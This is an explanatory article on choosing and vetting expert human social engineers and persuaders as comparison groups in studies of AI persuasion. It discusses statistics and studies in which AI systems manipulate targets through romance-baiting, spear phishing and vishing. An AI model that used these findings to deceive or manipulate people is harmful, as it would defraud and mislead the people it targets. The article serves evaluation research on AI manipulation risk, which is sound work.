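# Recruiting and qualifying expert human social engineers as comparison groups for AI

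## What a human comparison group shows

A human comparison group is a set of people who do the same task as an AI system so that researchers can compare the results. In persuasion research, the task is to change what another person believes or does. The human or AI who attempts this is the persuader, and the other person is the target. Such comparisons matter more now that AI developers report on manipulation when they release a model, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 3 Pro. They also matter because criminals could use a persuasive AI system to manipulate people into harmful decisions, a risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes.

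Studies of this kind often report that an AI system is as good as a human expert, or better, but this means little until the reader knows which humans took part. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, separates four levels of persuasive ability: the median person, the median professional at the task, the best people alive, and a level beyond all of them. "Human expert" could mean the second level or the third, and an average salesperson is far less persuasive than the best politician of a generation. Experts also differ in their methods, since a champion debater wins with arguments while a penetration tester, hired by an organisation to attack it and find its weaknesses, may win by posing as someone else. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI,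 likewise warns that outsiders struggle to interpret a comparison with experts when they cannot tell what kind of expert it refers to.

### Social engineering, persuasion and manipulation

Social engineering means influencing people, usually through deception, to reveal information or take an action. The *social engineering* entry in the computer security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions. The narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, while the broadest adds unauthorised access and fraud that depend on winning the person's trust. Phishing relies on deceptive messages sent widely, and one definition in NIST's *phishing* entry treats it as a digital form of social engineering. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, and vishing is deception by phone call.

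*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence intended to change a person's belief or behaviour. It treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a type of manipulation. By these definitions, all social engineering is persuasion, and most of it is manipulation to obtain information, access or money.

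Other writers distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and that people often confuse it with manipulation. Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and none fits every case. For example, defining manipulation as hidden influence includes deception but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which happen in plain view and which people also call manipulation.

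Researchers cannot tell from a target's change of mind alone whether the persuader used a good argument or a lie. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy", and they count manipulative cues in the AI's messages separately. The frequency of those cues did not consistently predict whether the AI succeeded. So the broad sense of persuasion is the workable one for a contest, provided that the researchers state which methods the persuaders were free to use. If an AI beats debaters who argued honestly, that is evidence of how well it argues, but much weaker evidence of how it would do in a contest where both sides may lie.

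### How the comparison works

Researchers need to assign each target to the AI or a human at random. With enough targets, the two groups will be similar in age, opinions, suspicion and anything else that might affect the result, so a difference in outcome comes from the persuaders or from luck. If the humans wrote to a firm's accountants and the AI wrote to its sales staff, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the persuaders' skill or the targets' gullibility.

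Many designs also have a control condition, in which targets go through a similar procedure without the persuader's attempt. People's answers drift when someone asks them the same question twice, and researchers need to know how much would have changed anyway. Let A, H and C stand for the average outcome among targets who met the AI, a human persuader and the control. The AI's effect is A − C and the humans' effect is H − C. The AI's lead is

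(A − C) − (H − C) = A − H,

so the control drops out of the lead. It does not drop out of the ratio (A − C) / (H − C). A claim that an AI is "twice as persuasive" as people therefore depends on the choice of control, and a claim that it is ahead by so many points does not.

Controls vary a good deal between studies. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in the control condition read static information cards chosen to favour one side. If the cards persuaded people a little on their own, the measured effect of the AI is only what the conversation added. The same AI would probably show a larger effect if the control were a chat about nothing in particular. The study had 10,101 participants in three countries but no human persuaders, so its results can show that the model moved people further than the cards did, but not whether a person would have moved them as far.

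The comparison also depends on which outcome a study measures. Attitude studies ask targets to rate their agreement with a statement, often from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Security studies count clicks on a link or disclosures of information. The review *Social Engineering Attacks* (2026) lists one that used a commercial phishing simulator and concerned employees entering personal data on a fraudulent website. Outcomes can also be donations or other payments, which put the target's own money at stake. A target can click a link in a moment of inattention, but typing in a password or giving away money leaves time for doubt, so a system that equals experts at getting clicks may still do worse than they do at getting passwords.

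### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company allows researchers to send test phishing messages to its staff. Two hundred employees receive a message that an AI wrote and another 200 receive one by human experts. The AI's messages draw 42 clicks (21%) and the experts' draw 40 (20%), a difference of 1 percentage point (pp), the unit for differences between percentages. How far could luck have moved that figure? The standard error, which measures the expected scatter, is

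√(0.21 × 0.79 / 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 pp.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimated difference, here from −6.9 to +8.9 pp. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in 95% of repeated studies. Because this interval includes zero, the difference is "not significant", but the data are compatible with an AI that draws anywhere from almost seven fewer clicks per hundred messages than the experts to almost nine more. The result therefore doesn't show that the AI matched the experts.

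Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a medical trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the stated calculation called for 1,800. Its investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval allowed differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Researchers still mistake non-significant results for evidence of no difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "non-significant" results*, point out that such a result can occur because there is no meaningful difference, or because the sample was too small or too variable to detect one.

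Showing parity takes stronger evidence. Researchers have to state a margin in advance and then show that the difference lies within it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. One test has to reject the possibility that the AI is worse by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by the margin or more. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. The table continues the invented example with a margin of 5 percentage points either way.

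| Targets per group | AI clicks | Expert clicks | 95% interval for the difference (pp) | 90% interval (pp) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 20% | −6.9 to 8.9 | −5.6 to 7.6 | Undetermined |
| 3,000 | 21% | 20% | −1.0 to 3.0 | −0.7 to 2.7 | Parity |
| 20,000 | 21% | 20% | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Parity, with a small AI lead |
| 3,000 | 28% | 20% | 5.8 to 10.2 | 6.2 to 9.8 | AI ahead, no parity |

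The first three rows have identical click rates, so whether each study is inconclusive or shows parity depends only on its number of targets. In the third row, the difference is statistically significant, but the two sides are still at parity because the difference is smaller than the margin.

Lakens also gives a formula for the number of targets. For 80% power (an 80% chance of demonstrating parity when the true difference is zero), each group needs about 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / d² targets, where d is the margin divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. A click rate of 20% has a standard deviation of 0.4, so a margin of 0.05 gives d = 0.125 and roughly 1,100 targets per group. Halving the margin quadruples that number.

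The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the margin. Where no theory or practical threshold supplies one, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. This is reasonable for a laboratory with a fixed budget, but it lets researchers claim parity from a small study by using a wide margin. A margin of 5 percentage points allows up to 50 extra clicks per thousand messages, which a security officer might not regard as a tie. Showing that an AI "matches or beats" the experts requires less than showing parity. Researchers only have to rule out that the AI is worse by more than the margin, and the claim still holds if the AI is far better.

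Pooling studies does not remove the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined direct comparisons of AI and human messages and found a standardised difference (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. This estimate is close to zero and fairly precise, but about 76% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. An average near zero can include some settings where AI is more persuasive and others where people are, and it does not guarantee a similar result for any particular group of experts.

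The calculation in the table treats every target as a separate piece of evidence. If three experts wrote all 3,000 messages, the study would include many targets but only three experts, so the true uncertainty about experts in general would be much wider than the interval in the table.

### The Oxford–AISI study

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with several kinds of skilled persuader on a common task. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two other universities ran four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets. They registered their plans publicly before collecting the data for this work, referred to here as the Oxford–AISI study.

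In the first three experiments, each target first rated their agreement with one of ten stances on UK policy, scored as the average of three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigned the target at random, on arrival, to a text chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader or the control, an AI that chatted about a neutral, non-political subject. The researchers did not tell targets whether their partner was a human or a machine. A chat ran for two to ten turns, each consisting of a message from the target and a reply. The medians were six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards the target rated the stance again. A persuader's effect is the shift in average agreement relative to the control, in percentage points.

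Many targets returned for several sessions, so there were more conversations than people. The statistical model accounts for these repeat sessions and for the similarity among one persuader's conversations, so it does not treat each conversation as fully independent evidence. Unlike studies of written messages, live matching required a human persuader to be free, and targets assigned to humans found a partner less often than those assigned to the AI. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched targets in each experiment left before giving a final answer. Such departures can undo the benefit of random assignment if they are more common in one group, as they were in the first two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the difference between AI and humans under extreme assumptions about who had left, and the direction of the difference did not change.

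The final experiment measured donations instead of opinions, because earlier work had found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. Targets talked with an AI, a professional fundraiser or the control partner, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Nobody in any of the four experiments tried to obtain a password or a click, so the study provides only indirect evidence about social engineering.

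### Four decisions about the humans

Adding more targets cannot correct for a badly chosen comparison group. If the human persuaders are unskilled, unmotivated or rushed, H falls while A stays the same, so the AI's lead grows even though the AI has not changed. Researchers therefore have to decide who the persuaders will be, how to verify their skill, how to pay them and how much time to give them.

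The choice of people determines what the result can show. Fundraisers are a sensible standard for an AI that asks for donations but a poor one for an AI that impersonates a colleague on the phone. Their skill has to be verified separately, because a title or ten years in a job shows experience, and an experienced person may not be good at this task in this medium. Pay affects effort. An expert on a flat fee earns the same for a careless conversation as for a careful one, while a prize for results gives the persuaders a reason to try if they believe they can win it. Time matters both before the contest, when people study the subject or the target, and during it, when a person needs a minute or more to write what an AI produces almost at once.

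## Choosing which experts fit the claim

Who belongs in a comparison group depends on what the researchers want to claim. The most modest claim, that an AI persuades better than a typical person, calls for a random sample of the public. A claim that the AI could replace the people an attacker or a campaign would otherwise hire calls for working professionals. To claim that it exceeds the best humans, researchers need people who have already proved that they are among the best at the task. Results from one of these groups often give weak support to a claim that calls for another.

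### Three claims and their pools

In the Oxford–AISI study, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited groups relevant to all three claims. Their random laypeople were 132 workers from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, in proportions that matched the UK population. The AI shifted attitudes 8.2 percentage points further than this group did. Its lead was 5.9 points over 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, 5.6 over the top performers from a persuasion tournament among laypeople, and 4.6 over elite competitive debaters. The AI's lead over the random laypeople was almost 80% larger than its lead over the debaters.

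If an AI beats the best people at a task, it also beats typical people at it. This inference fails when the task changes, for instance from debating policy to persuading people by phone to hand over their savings.

A claim that AI could replace professionals also depends on how those professionals normally work. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that campaigns could use AI in place of the professional persuaders they employ by text. Their donation experiment is good evidence for this. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and the AI still obtained 14.7 percentage points more of each target's £1 bonus. But canvassers usually meet donors in person, and the experiment required them to type. A charity deciding whether to replace its doorstep team would need a comparison with canvassers working in person.

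If a claim is about the best humans, the number of people tested matters. *TasteVal* (2026) tests AI systems' judgement about research experiments. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt is the human standard. The researchers had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This standard is stricter than the average attempt, but the better of two people is seldom the best in a field. If skill follows a normal distribution, the better of two randomly chosen people is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the pool's mean, while the best of 100 is about 2.5 above it.

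Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders in their first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's. This is strong evidence about the kinds of people who took part, but the researchers acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians may do better.

### A scam study without scammers

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers build an emotional bond over weeks of messages and then steer the victim into a fake investment. In the experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages for seven days with two partners, a human and an AI agent. The volunteers believed both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten volunteers (46%) and the humans about four (18%). Gressel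 and colleagues call the humans "operators" and conclude that AI may be able to fully automate these scams, which is a replacement claim.

The operators were recruits from the first author's university who had received six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues concede that real scammers have months of practice and, where they are victims of forced labour, a desperate motive to succeed, so they treat the operators' performance as a conservative estimate of what a criminal syndicate can do. If they are right, any lead the AI has over real scammers is smaller than 28 percentage points, and the experiment cannot show whether it has one.

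Their own interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds show a second mismatch. Low-level workers make contact and build trust, then hand the victim to senior specialists, who extract the money. The request to install an app imitated that last stage, so novices did a job that syndicates reserve for their most skilled people. The low-level workers also already have help from AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported that operators used ChatGPT in their daily work, for instance to draft replies. A person writing unaided therefore no longer quite matches the worker a fully automated system would replace.

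The novices are a better match for the trust-building stage, because syndicates take on people without experience, train them from playbooks and give them scripts to copy. The volunteers' higher trust in the AI is therefore somewhat better evidence about low-level workers than the app result is about the specialists. Even so, the experiment directly supports only a narrower claim, that an AI agent outperformed briefly trained university recruits.

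A vague label can hide the same problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), emails by "human experts" and fully automated AI emails each drew clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. If each of the study's four types of email went to a quarter of its 101 participants, the true difference between experts and AI could be almost 30 percentage points in either direction. "Human experts" might mean penetration testers who send such emails for a living or academics who study them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires evaluators who report an expert baseline to state the number of participants, how they were recruited, their specific field, and their education or professional experience. Persuasion studies could adopt the same rule with little extra work.

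### Where the candidates learned their skill

The table describes the usual work of nine kinds of people whom researchers might recruit. Individuals vary a good deal within each row.

| Candidates | Usual medium | Does the job involve deception? | How quickly results come back | What may not transfer to a typed chat with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testers | Email, phone, site visits, technical intrusion | Yes, with the client's permission | Minutes to days | Technical skill; research on the organisation; false identities, if the rules forbid them |
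| Phone-based social engineers | Live calls | Yes, within agreed rules | Seconds to minutes | Voice, tone and timing |
| Salespeople | Calls, meetings, email | Not officially, though some mislead | Minutes for small sales, months for large contracts | Product knowledge; choice of promising customers; follow-up |
| Fundraisers | Doorstep, street, phone | No | Minutes | Physical presence; reading faces |
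| Negotiators | Meetings and calls | Sometimes, through bluffing | Hours to months | Power to offer concessions; a continuing relationship |
| Debaters | Speeches before judges | No, though they often argue a side they did not choose | Within hours, from the judges | Delivery; an audience that has to listen and weigh the arguments |
| Professional propagandists | Posts, articles and video for large audiences | Often | Hours for views and shares; changes in belief may never come to light | Repetition, volume and networks of accounts |
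| Convicted or active scammers | Messaging apps, phone, email | Yes | Minutes to months | Choice of victims; scripts; weeks of contact |
| Top crowdworkers | Typed online tasks | Only if the study allows it | Often only news of whether they advanced | Little, if the contest keeps the format in which they qualified |

Some of these pools mix experts and novices. *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks* (McKay) describes an annual contest at a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where contestants phone companies from a soundproof booth and try to extract information within a time limit. Contestants include seasoned professionals, salespeople, marketing staff and complete newcomers, so having competed is weak evidence of skill. In 2024 the two organisers, both experienced penetration testers, narrowly beat an AI caller. A single contest between two people and one system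 is weak evidence about phone experts in general, and this one predates the AI systems now in use, though it did let the humans work in the medium they knew.

Convicted scammers may well also be less careful or less skilled than those who avoid arrest. Gressel and colleagues report that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators of romance-baiting. Scammers of any kind also depend heavily on choosing their victims. They ask early on about work, money and family, and drop people who are poor, sceptical or slow to reply. A study that assigns targets at random doesn't test this skill, so it can show who is more persuasive with a given target but may understate what a scammer achieves in a week's work.

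The chat format can also put people at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the conversations, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. They note that this may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers. One former worker told Gressel and colleagues that copying and pasting scripted dialogue was the job, so a scammer in such a contest would lose one of their main methods. Experts may also adapt less well than one would expect. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, a paper on leaders with specialist knowledge, describes inflexibility in changing situations as a known pitfall of expert performance.

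If the claim is about phone calls, the contest should take place by phone. If it is about text, the best recruits are people who already persuade by text, since an employer would choose them for the work. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found only small advantages for video over text in political messages, which suggests that persuaders keep some of their persuasiveness without voice and face. But a phone-based social engineer who has to sound like a hurried colleague from the IT department would probably lose much more by switching to text.

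For single written messages, researchers can compare the AI with human texts that have already worked, so no expert has to write against a clock or learn a new interface. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared 720 messages from 24 language models with ten human messages that earlier research had found persuasive. Because a fixed text can't be adapted to a target's objections, this comparison doesn't show how the AI would perform against humans in conversation.

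### What makes someone an expert

Researchers still have to decide who within a pool counts as an expert, and the research literature offers two main approaches. One relies on experience, credentials and peer opinion, while the other requires reproducibly superior performance. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* illustrates the danger of the first approach with an astrologer, who may reason consistently and eloquently about the planets without predicting anything.

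The choice of criterion can greatly change who counts as an expert. *Development of general expertise factor*, a study of gymnastics coaches, applied three criteria to the same people. Of these coaches, 70.4% qualified as experts by education, 48.5% by experience, and 17.4% by the competitive success of their athletes. Recruiting by education would therefore produce a pool about four times as large as recruiting by athletes' success, and presumably a weaker one.

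The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson was the best-known advocate of defining expertise by measured performance. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, distinguish deliberate practice, in which a qualified teacher sets exercises with clear goals and immediate feedback, from "naïve practice", which includes simply doing one's job. They also object to a study that defined expert teachers as people with more than ten years' experience, because nobody had measured how well they taught.

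Researchers dispute how much practice matters. One meta-analysis found that practice explained 26% of the variation in performance at games but less than 1% in the professions. Ericsson and Harwell argue that it included many activities that were not deliberate practice. When they reanalyzed the studies that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variation, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. Neither side gives someone recruiting persuaders any reason to treat years in a job as a measure of skill.

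James Shanteau, another psychologist of expertise, and his colleagues proposed a test that can be used when nobody knows the right answer. As Lee (2012) summarises it, experts must tell different cases apart and do so consistently. A livestock judge, for instance, should give different scores to different animals and similar scores to the same animal on two occasions. Researchers have applied the test to auditing, hiring and medical assessment. Its weakness is that someone can pass it and still be wrong, as the eloquent astrologer could. Researchers who run a persuasion contest have less need of it, because they can observe directly whether the target changes an answer, clicks a link or donates.

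Larrick and Feiler add that experience can provide accurate feedback only where events are predictable enough to learn from. A fundraiser learns within minutes whether a donor has given, but cannot see whether another approach would have worked better on the same person. A propagandist may never find out whether anyone's beliefs changed. The table's feedback column is therefore a rough guide to which jobs are most likely to teach people something through long experience.

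### How experience can mislead

Political campaigns provide the most direct test of whether professionals know what persuades people. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) first measured the effects of 172 messages that practitioners had used in campaigns. The messages covered 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or none, and then asked for their opinions.

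Broockman and colleagues then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict those effects. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, and 91% said they directly helped develop messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated the effects, but after an adjustment for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than theirs. The same was true of highly experienced practitioners and of those who considered themselves experts on the issue. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, notes from an interview with Broockman that the practitioners also disagreed with one another, rather than sharing a mistaken rule of thumb.

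A lack of feedback might explain this. Winning or losing an election teaches a campaign little about any single message, and *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, a page from Grow Progress, which sells message testing, reports that only 53% of the practitioners in the study often used rigorous tests. But Broockman and colleagues found that differences in practitioners' information environments did not explain who predicted well, so access to better evidence may not be enough.

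The study measured prediction, which is only part of persuasion. People who cannot rank written messages might still do well in a conversation, where they can tell from each reply whether an argument is working. The study also did not test whether professionals write better messages than laypeople, because every message came from professionals. But it does undermine the assumption that experienced practitioners know which arguments will work, which weakens the case for choosing a comparison group by seniority.

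Among the 1,034 people who made predictions for *Politicizing mask-wearing*, however, academics and practitioners of behavioural science were more accurate than laypeople about how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. All three groups overestimated the effects. The study covered only seven messages on one subject, a much narrower test than that of Broockman and colleagues, but it is a reason not to dismiss professional judgement entirely.

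Peer recognition has similar problems. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 specialists in fields such as medicine and ecology to rate how well they and their peers would answer factual questions in their own area. The ratings did not significantly predict accuracy in any of the six workshops, though they did correlate with experience (0.49 to 0.84). Participants agreed on who the experts were even when most of them had only just met and had heard a one-minute introduction from each person.

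Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to rule out a modest relationship between reputation and accuracy. In five of the six, the more highly rated people were slightly more accurate after the participants had discussed the questions. Reputation may therefore help predict accuracy, but much less than the participants assumed. Someone who recruits penetration testers by asking other penetration testers for names will probably get a list of experienced people, some of whom are ordinary at the task.

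### Hiring professionals without a test

There is nevertheless a good argument for accepting recognised professionals without testing them. A charity that needs fundraisers, or a government that needs propagandists, usually hires on the basis of CVs, references and reputation. If these are poor guides to skill, many of the people it hires will be mediocre persuaders, and an AI would be replacing them. Researchers who tested all the applicants and kept only the best would set a standard that few employers meet. They might then conclude that the AI cannot yet do the job when it already does it better than the people employed to do it.

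For replacement claims, the average professional is the right comparison, provided that the recruits resemble the people who actually do the work. This is hard to ensure because employers keep selecting after they hire. A firm that counts donations or sales can let its weakest performers go, and scam syndicates reserve the final stage for their best operators. An advertisement for a research study, however, may attract professionals who have spare time because their work is going badly. Researchers can reduce this risk by recruiting through an employer and asking for a cross-section of its current staff. They can also measure everyone's skill without excluding anyone, so that the average represents the profession and readers can see how far its better members exceed that average.

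The argument does not support a claim that an AI exceeds the best humans, because that claim is about skill and a job title is weak evidence of skill. Hackenburg and colleagues' canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and they shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points relative to the control. The laypeople who came through the three-week tournament shifted them by 7.2 points. The gap is too small to rank the two groups, and the canvassers worked in an unfamiliar medium. But if experience were a reliable sign of skill at this task, the canvassers should have been clearly ahead.

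## Recruiting penetration testers and phone-based social engineers

Clients hire penetration testers and phone-based social engineers to deceive the clients' own staff as criminals would, which makes these professionals the obvious comparison group for a claim about AI and phishing or vishing. They are hard to vet, however, because their results usually go into confidential reports. Several studies comparing AI with human attackers have also relied on other people, such as academics who study phishing.

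### Jobs, certificates and references

A red team imitates a real attacker against an organisation that has agreed to the test. It may get in by email or phone, or through an unpatched server or an unlocked door. Its members specialise, so someone can spend years writing intrusion software without ever speaking to a target. A job on a red team is therefore good evidence that a person can work within rules and that an employer finds them useful, but weak evidence that they can persuade anyone.

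Researchers can learn more from what a candidate personally does than from their job title. They can ask how many phishing messages the candidate wrote last year, how many calls they made, and whether they devised the approach themselves or used the firm's standard template. A tester who planned and made 200 calls is plausibly an expert on phone calls. A colleague with the same title who sent one template to 50,000 employees has shown much less expertise, even if many of them clicked.

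Certificates have a similar weakness. The OSCP, from the training company OffSec, is one of the best-known for penetration testers. Candidates spend almost 24 hours breaking into a set of computers, then write a report. The exam is a demanding test of technical skill, but candidates don't have to persuade anyone. A certificate in social engineering is more relevant, as long as candidates had to influence a real person to earn it. If they only answered questions about the principles of influence, the certificate just shows that they know the theory.

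Clients can vouch for a tester's honesty and discretion, which matter a great deal when someone is going to deceive people for a study. They are less able to judge persuasive skill, because they see only the outcome of one attack on one workforce. A tester might report that 30% of a client's employees clicked, but click rates vary widely between workplaces and messages. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, lists two earlier training campaigns at a single German university. In one, 5.3% of academic staff clicked, and in the other, 7.0% of non-academic staff did. The paper also cites a study in which AI-written phishing emails had click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. A tester who reached 30% at a small firm may be no more skilled than one who reached 6% at that university.

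A tester's success rate is more informative when the client also sent a standard message to a random share of the same employees. If the tester's email succeeded with 18% of recipients and the standard one with 6%, the gap can't be due to careless staff. Few testers will have such figures, but these figures are better evidence of skill than a longer CV.

### What EU rules demand of testers

Financial regulators have specified in some detail who may carry out realistic test attacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate attackers who plausibly threaten the firm and target its live systems. TIBER-EU, a framework from the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks, describes how to run such tests.

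Under DORA, testers must be highly suitable and reputable, with expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They must be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They also need professional indemnity insurance and independent assurance that they manage the risks of the test properly. A supplementary regulation from 2025 requires external testers to provide at least five references from earlier assignments. Their team must include a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The regulation lists social engineering among the relevant skills, along with exploit development and physical intrusion.

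Most of these conditions protect the bank, since a careless tester could bring down a payment system or leak customer data. None of them requires a measured test of persuasion. They also apply largely to the team as a whole, so a team could qualify with only one good caller, or perhaps with none if its strengths lie elsewhere.

The EU's DORA rules are still useful for defining a pool of recruits. If the claim is that AI could replace the people banks hire for phishing tests, "staff who do the social engineering at firms that qualify under DORA" describes the right professionals precisely, and another laboratory could recruit from the same pool. The rules are less useful for testing whether AI exceeds the best human social engineers, because meeting the EU's conditions does little to show that a recruit is one of the best.

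### The DEF CON contest as a credential

The vishing contest at the DEF CON hacker conference comes closer to a test of persuasion. Contestants research a company for weeks, then make timed calls and earn points for each objective, which is typically to get an employee to reveal a particular piece of information about the company.

Live calls test the ability to respond immediately to unexpected questions, which email does not. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* describes a 2024 call to a Ferrari executive from someone apparently impersonating the company's chief executive. The executive grew suspicious and asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him. The caller couldn't answer, and the attempt failed. A contestant who does well at DEF CON has probably kept several conversations going through awkward moments like this one, in front of an audience.

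Because newcomers compete too, only a high placing counts for much, and luck has a large influence on a single contest. Suppose that two equally good callers each attempt 20 objectives and have an even chance of achieving each one. The standard deviation of the difference between their totals is

√(2 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2 objectives.

They will finish three or more objectives apart in about 43% of such contests, and five or more apart in about 15%. Real contests are probably noisier, because a suspicious receptionist can end a call before the contestant reaches the remaining objectives, and contestants who call different companies face different staff. Researchers should prefer people who have placed well in several years, and ask for call scores separately from any research scores, because someone who is excellent at research may be only average on the phone.

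In the 2024 match between the contest's organisers and an AI caller, the winner depended on how objectives were scored. The AI achieved 17 objectives and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450 because they achieved more valuable objectives. Theirs were worth 125 points on average and the AI's about 85.

Unequal points are reasonable because an attacker gains more from some facts than from others, and people guard the valuable ones more carefully. A simple count of objectives would reward a caller who collected trivia. But the 50-point margin was smaller than the average value of one objective on either side, and slightly different weights would have reversed the result. Researchers using this format should fix the weights before the calls and also publish the unweighted count.

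### Who wrote the human emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* found a tie between AI and "human experts", but in the larger study by Czybik and colleagues, the human emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. The table compares how the two sides worked.

| | *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* | Czybik and colleagues |
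|---|---|---|
| Human writer | "Human experts", neither named nor counted in the description of the method | One senior researcher with expertise in phishing |
| Human messages | One email for a group of about 25 people | 100 emails, each for one person |
| What the human email drew on | The group's general background as students and researchers | Public information about the individual |
| What the AI emails drew on | Each person's projects, interests and collaborators | Public information about the individual |
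| AI models | GPT-4o for research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing | Small models on the researchers' own hardware |
| Clicks on human emails | 54% | 24.2% (24 of 99 delivered) |
| Clicks on AI emails | 54% | 10.4% (330 of 3,177 delivered) |

Czybik and colleagues report the AI's click rate as 10.0% of all 3,310 emails sent. The click rates in the table are percentages of delivered emails for both sides.

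### One email against many

The human and AI emails tied at 54%, but they differed in the method of attack as well as the writer. For the human group, the researchers chose a topic broad enough to suit everyone, so they could use a single text. They followed published advice on making an email credible and relevant, and on influence through authority and scarcity. The AI searched for information about each person and wrote to them individually. In the survey that followed, about 40% of responses in the AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the human group.

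The human email did as well as the AI's with much less information. An expert who had the same profiles and wrote to each person separately might have beaten the AI. But the recipients came from universities and the email was about research opportunities, so most of them may have found it relevant without personalization.

The design is arguably realistic. To time manual work, the researchers prepared fully personalised emails for four targets by hand. Each took about 34 minutes, so 25 would have taken some 14 hours. A human attacker with many targets and limited time might well write one email for all of them, and a study of whether AI could replace that attacker can reasonably let the human do the same. But the result then compares what each side can do with little effort, and is poor evidence that the AI writes as persuasively as an expert trying to fool one particular person.

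It is also unclear whether a working penetration tester was involved. The description of the human email uses the first person ("we chose"), which suggests that the researchers wrote it or at least planned it. One of them, Arun Vishwanath, developed the V-Triad, the method for making phishing emails credible and relevant that the human email followed. The researchers know phishing well, so "experts" is fair, but they may not be the professional red team that a reader might picture. The abstract of the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates and again refers to "human experts" without identifying them.

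The click rate is imprecise because the group was small. Since 54% of 25 people is not a whole number, the group was probably slightly larger or smaller. Both 13 clicks from 24 people and 14 from 26 would fit, and either gives a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to just over 70%. A single message also can't show how much results vary between experts.

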